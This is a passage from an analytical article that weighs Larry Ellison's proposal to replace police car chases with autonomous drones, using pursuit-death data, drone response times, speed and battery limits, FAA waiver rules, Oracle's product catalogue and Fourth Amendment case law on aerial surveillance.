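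Diamandis is better on the dangers. He worries about a world in which "the powerful can see everyone, while no one can see them", and says transparency builds trust only "when it points both ways". Ellison set no such condition. Novak agrees with Diamandis but replies that the technology will not by itself put cameras in the rooms where powerful people make decisions, so legislators would have to require them. Diamandis also advises parents to teach their children that "the best privacy strategy is integrity", but this advice would have done little to help the boy at Kenwood, who had done nothing wrong.

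In *Xprize founder Peter Diamandis says humans behave better when they are being watched*, Constantin (2026) points to cities that have already decided against surveillance and covered their cameras with trash bags.

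## Drones in place of police car chases

Ellison's third claim was that drones arrive faster than police cars and should replace them in following fleeing drivers. In 404 Media's transcript, he then adds the fragment "a new generation of autonomous drones" and moves on to forest fires. He probably meant that the drones following cars would also fly themselves, but he says "It's all done autonomously with AI" only after the fire example.

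### Deaths in police chases

*Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,352 police pursuit deaths in the federal database of fatal crashes, an average of 423 a year. Deaths rose by about 2 per cent a year even after adjusting for population and the number of crashes. According to Denver7, the worst year on record was 2022, with 577 deaths, 40 per cent more than in 2019.

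Federal pursuit data undercount deaths. Gollan and Neilson (2024), reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle, combined the data with court files, police records and local news and found that at least 3,336 people died in pursuits from 2017 to 2022. The federal data for the first five of those years omitted 662 deaths, partly because the agency in charge excludes cases in which an officer rams a car on purpose.

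Estimates of how many victims had nothing to do with the chase vary widely. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that between 1996 and 2015, 29 per cent of the dead were in uninvolved vehicles and 4 per cent were bystanders outside a vehicle. Gollan and Neilson, in the Chronicle, identified at least 551 bystanders, about 17 per cent of their total. Their count is a minimum and covers later years, which may explain some of the difference. Adding the passengers of fleeing drivers, who may have had no say in the decision to flee, brings the Chronicle's share to more than half, the Miami New Times reported.

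Gollan and Neilson examined 1,877 of the deaths in detail. In 1,562 of them, police had started the chase over a traffic infraction, a nonviolent crime or no crime at all.

Police could therefore save many lives without drones by chasing less. Milwaukee limited chases to suspected violent felons in 2010, and pursuits fell by nearly 60 per cent the next year. New York's police instead went from about 8 pursuits a month to more than 160. Jeff Asher's *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits* summarises a 2026 study of that period by John Hall and Justin Nix. Collisions rose in proportion to pursuits, and the researchers found no credible evidence that the extra chases reduced crime.

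Many police leaders reply that drivers who get away will flee again, and that officers may never identify someone who escapes in a stolen car. A drone would help most with this problem, because it gives officers a better chance of catching the driver after they stop chasing. Giving up the chase is what prevents the crash.

### From launch to arrest

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police send a drone to an emergency call before or instead of a patrol car. The drone waits in a charging box on a roof. David Cameron, who runs the programme in Campbell, California, explains in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Drone Debrief* that when a call comes in, the box opens and the drone flies a pre-programmed route to the address. A pilot at a screen directs the camera and tells officers what they will find. The officers make any arrest, and the drone returns to its box to recharge.

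Ellison was right that drones are fast. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, they leave their three docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). A trial in Oceanside, California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Police quoted by the FAA said their drones arrived three to six minutes before officers and handled about a quarter of emergency calls without an officer. Departments have an interest in reporting good results, but a drone launched from a nearby roof should arrive first because it can fly over traffic.

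Police can send a drone to a fixed address more easily than to a fleeing car. Drones can still follow moving vehicles, though, and police used them this way before Ellison's speech. In February 2019, a drone in Chula Vista, California, reached a domestic assault before any officer. It followed the man's motorcycle and the woman's car for more than a dozen blocks while police closed in and made two arrests, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

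### When drivers flee

The clearest recent success came in Palm Springs, California, in July 2026. A teenager on an electric two-wheeler was breaking traffic laws downtown and seemed to want a chase, according to *Police drones helping officers track suspects and avoid dangerous pursuits* (McKinney, 2026). Officers refused to chase him and followed him by drone until they could arrest him, the trade site Officer.com reported in *Calif. Teen Seeking Police Chase Tracked by Drone Instead* (2026).

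Las Vegas police did the same with a stolen car on 31 January 2026. The driver ran red lights and drove the wrong way, then abandoned the car and ran into a house, where officers arrested him. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department credited the drone with helping it avoid a chase, but a police air unit was also overhead.

In both cases police avoided a chase from the start, rather than breaking one off because a drone had the car in view. In Washington County, Oregon, the drone helped only after a chase had ended in a crash. Deputies tried to stop a car linked to the theft of a washer and dryer, and after a short pursuit the driver hit two other cars and ran. The drone found him in back yards in Beaverton, according to DroneXL (2026).

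A driver may not slow down once patrol cars drop back. In Glendale, Arizona, a teenager in a stolen Kia got away from a patrol car but kept driving recklessly as a drone followed him, and he hit another vehicle, according to The Droning Company's *Drone tracks down joyriding teens* (2023). Asher describes a suspected shoplifter whom police chased only briefly. She drove erratically for several more miles and killed two teenagers.

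These cases suggest that a drone will prevent more crashes if it arrives before police turn on a siren. A driver who doesn't know that police are following has no reason to speed. Once a chase has begun, the drone may only film the crash. A handful of publicised incidents can't show how often either outcome occurs, so departments would need to publish every case in which a drone followed a car, including those where it lost the car.

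### Can a drone keep up?

No one on foot can outrun a police drone, but someone in a fast car can, despite the headline *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* on an article about the 14 drones used by police in St. Petersburg, Florida (Police1, 2026).

The American manufacturer Skydio lists a top speed of 45 mph for its X10, a drone many police departments fly. At that speed, it covers two miles in a straight line in about 2 minutes 40 seconds. A car fleeing at 90 mph would gain a mile and a half on it in two minutes, and would gain a mile in the same time even on a drone flying at 60 mph.

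City streets reduce the car's speed advantage. A driver crossing a street grid diagonally covers about 1.4 miles of road for every mile the drone flies, so a 45 mph drone can match a car averaging 63 mph. Few drivers can average that for long through traffic and junctions. The drone can also zoom in on a car some way ahead, and a department with several docks can launch another drone in the car's path.

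Gollan and Neilson describe a 2017 chase in Evansville, Indiana, that began when police tried to stop a driver whose licence plate belonged to another car. At first he turned after every block, which would have suited a drone. Then he reached a straight road and hit another car at 74 mph, killing a man and two small children. The chase lasted less than three minutes, so a drone could have helped only if it was already nearby.

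Battery life limits longer chases. Skydio advertises up to 40 minutes of flight for the X10, so a drone that has to return to its dock could fly at most 15 miles out at top speed, and less in practice because fast flight uses more power. High winds, heavy rain or ice can keep a drone on the ground. A driver can also disappear into a tunnel or a multi-storey car park and leave in a different car.

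### Who is flying, and how far the law allows

The FAA normally requires a pilot or an observer to keep a drone in sight, so departments need a waiver to send one across town. Some waivers are far too narrow for a car chase. One for extreme emergencies keeps the drone within 1,500 feet of its pilot, according to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*. Another, which the FAA introduced in November 2024, covers routine missions as well as emergencies and allows flights up to a mile beyond the pilot's sight, according to Police1. A car at 90 mph covers 1,500 feet in 11 seconds and a mile in 40 seconds.

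First-responder programmes can get broader permission, but in August 2026 the FAA was still deciding case by case, with a faster process for public safety agencies, according to Unmanned Aerial Online's *BVLOS Waivers in 2026* (2026). A proposed rule, Part 108, would set standard conditions for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA sent a draft for final review in July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

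Much of an ordinary drone flight is already automatic, including the launch, the route to an address and the return. Software can also keep a camera pointed at a moving car. But a person still has to choose the car and take responsibility for the flight. If two white saloons come out from under a bridge, the pilot must work out which one the police want. Ellison's phrase "very simple" describes flying to an address much better than it describes following a particular car.

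Ellison's detailed example of an autonomous drone was one that investigates a forest fire. Lukens, writing for Police1, replied that AI-powered cameras already watch for fires, though he thought drones might later fly specific missions by themselves. 404 Media called the results of millions of dollars spent on fire-prevention drones and AI underwhelming. Fixed cameras seem better suited to watching a forest all day, with a drone sent to check any smoke. Finding someone near a fire would not show that they started it, since they might be a hiker trying to get away.

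### Helicopters and GPS tags

Police have followed cars from the air for decades. A helicopter can fly at well over 100 mph and stay up for hours, so it doesn't have the drone's problems with speed and range. But helicopters are expensive, and most departments don't have one. A 2023 audit by the Los Angeles city controller put the cost of the city's police helicopters at almost $3,000 per flying hour. Drones are cheap enough to keep on several roofs, and one may well arrive before a helicopter. A large city could use a drone for the first few minutes and a helicopter if the driver reached a motorway.

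Police can also track a fleeing car with a GPS tag. A launcher on the front of a patrol car fires the sticky tag at the fleeing car, and officers then drop back and follow it on a map. Hendrix and colleagues cite field trials in which police caught 80 per cent of drivers, with no injuries or property damage. A tag can follow a car for much longer than a drone can, and it doesn't film anyone. However, an officer has to get close enough to fire it, so the driver usually knows the police are there. The tag can also miss or fall off.

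The Next Gen Road Safety Act, a bill in Congress co-authored by Representative Laura Friedman, would fund drones, devices that disable vehicles and "grapplers" that catch a fleeing car's rear tyre, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles.

### Did Oracle have drones?

If Ellison's "We have drones" meant a product Oracle sold, Oracle's October 2025 catalogue of police services does not support it. The catalogue lists a connection to the drone cameras of another company, "Aerodone", probably a misspelling of Aerodome, which the number-plate camera maker Flock Safety bought in 2024. The connection would only bring data from the drones into Oracle's dispatch system, so a dispatcher could not use it to steer a drone. Customers would have to get their own licences from the drone company.

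Even this connection was not yet on sale. Oracle describes it as "in a development phase", reserves the right to abandon it and promises not to bill anyone who orders it early. The entry also limits data to 100 gigabytes a month. If the video itself passes through the connection, the limit allows about 55 hours at four megabits per second, a typical rate for high-definition video. A busy drone programme could use that up in a week or two.

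Ellison may have meant that drones exist and police already fly them, which was true. Oracle may also have had drone prototypes that it never listed. But investors who heard "we have drones" right after a description of Oracle's own body cameras could easily have assumed that Oracle had drones too.

### Arrests and the people below

Lukens objected that a drone gathers information but officers "still have to respond and intervene". This is true, but it is a weak objection to replacing chases, because officers in a chase can't arrest the driver until the car stops or crashes either. With a drone overhead, they can wait until the driver parks and gets out. Waiting is also risky, because the driver may reach a house with other people inside, as happened in Las Vegas.

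The stronger objection is that a drone films everyone beneath it. Lukens noted that callers' phones can also supply live video, without the same constitutional risk. 404 Media reports that police have used drones to watch homeless encampments, house parties and a person "bouncing a ball against a garage". A department that buys drones to prevent deadly chases can also use them every day for much smaller matters, which may lead people to avoid lawful gatherings. The department could reduce the intrusion by keeping the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone reaches the car, and by deleting footage of anyone else.

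Lukens cited *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a case about planes that photographed the city. He wrote that the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, had found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. A three-judge panel ruled that way in November 2020, but the full court reversed the decision 8 to 7 in June 2021, more than three years before his article.

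The Baltimore planes photographed about 90 per cent of the city, roughly once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but the police could keep the pictures for 45 days and trace a dot back to where it came from. The majority held that police could use such a record to work out who people were and how they lived, so looking through it was a search, and the police had no warrant.

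Following one fleeing car is very different from recording everyone's movements over weeks. Police already have a reason to suspect the driver, and the chase lasts minutes and ends when they arrest the driver or lose the car. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a single journey. The Baltimore majority also distinguished short-term tracking from a weeks-long record of everyone's movements.

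The distinction depends on what police do with the footage. If a city flew drones all day, stored everything and let officers search it later, it would have something close to Baltimore's system with much sharper pictures. Ellison's proposal for car chases doesn't require this, but it would be necessary to fulfill his promise a minute earlier to record "everything that's going on."
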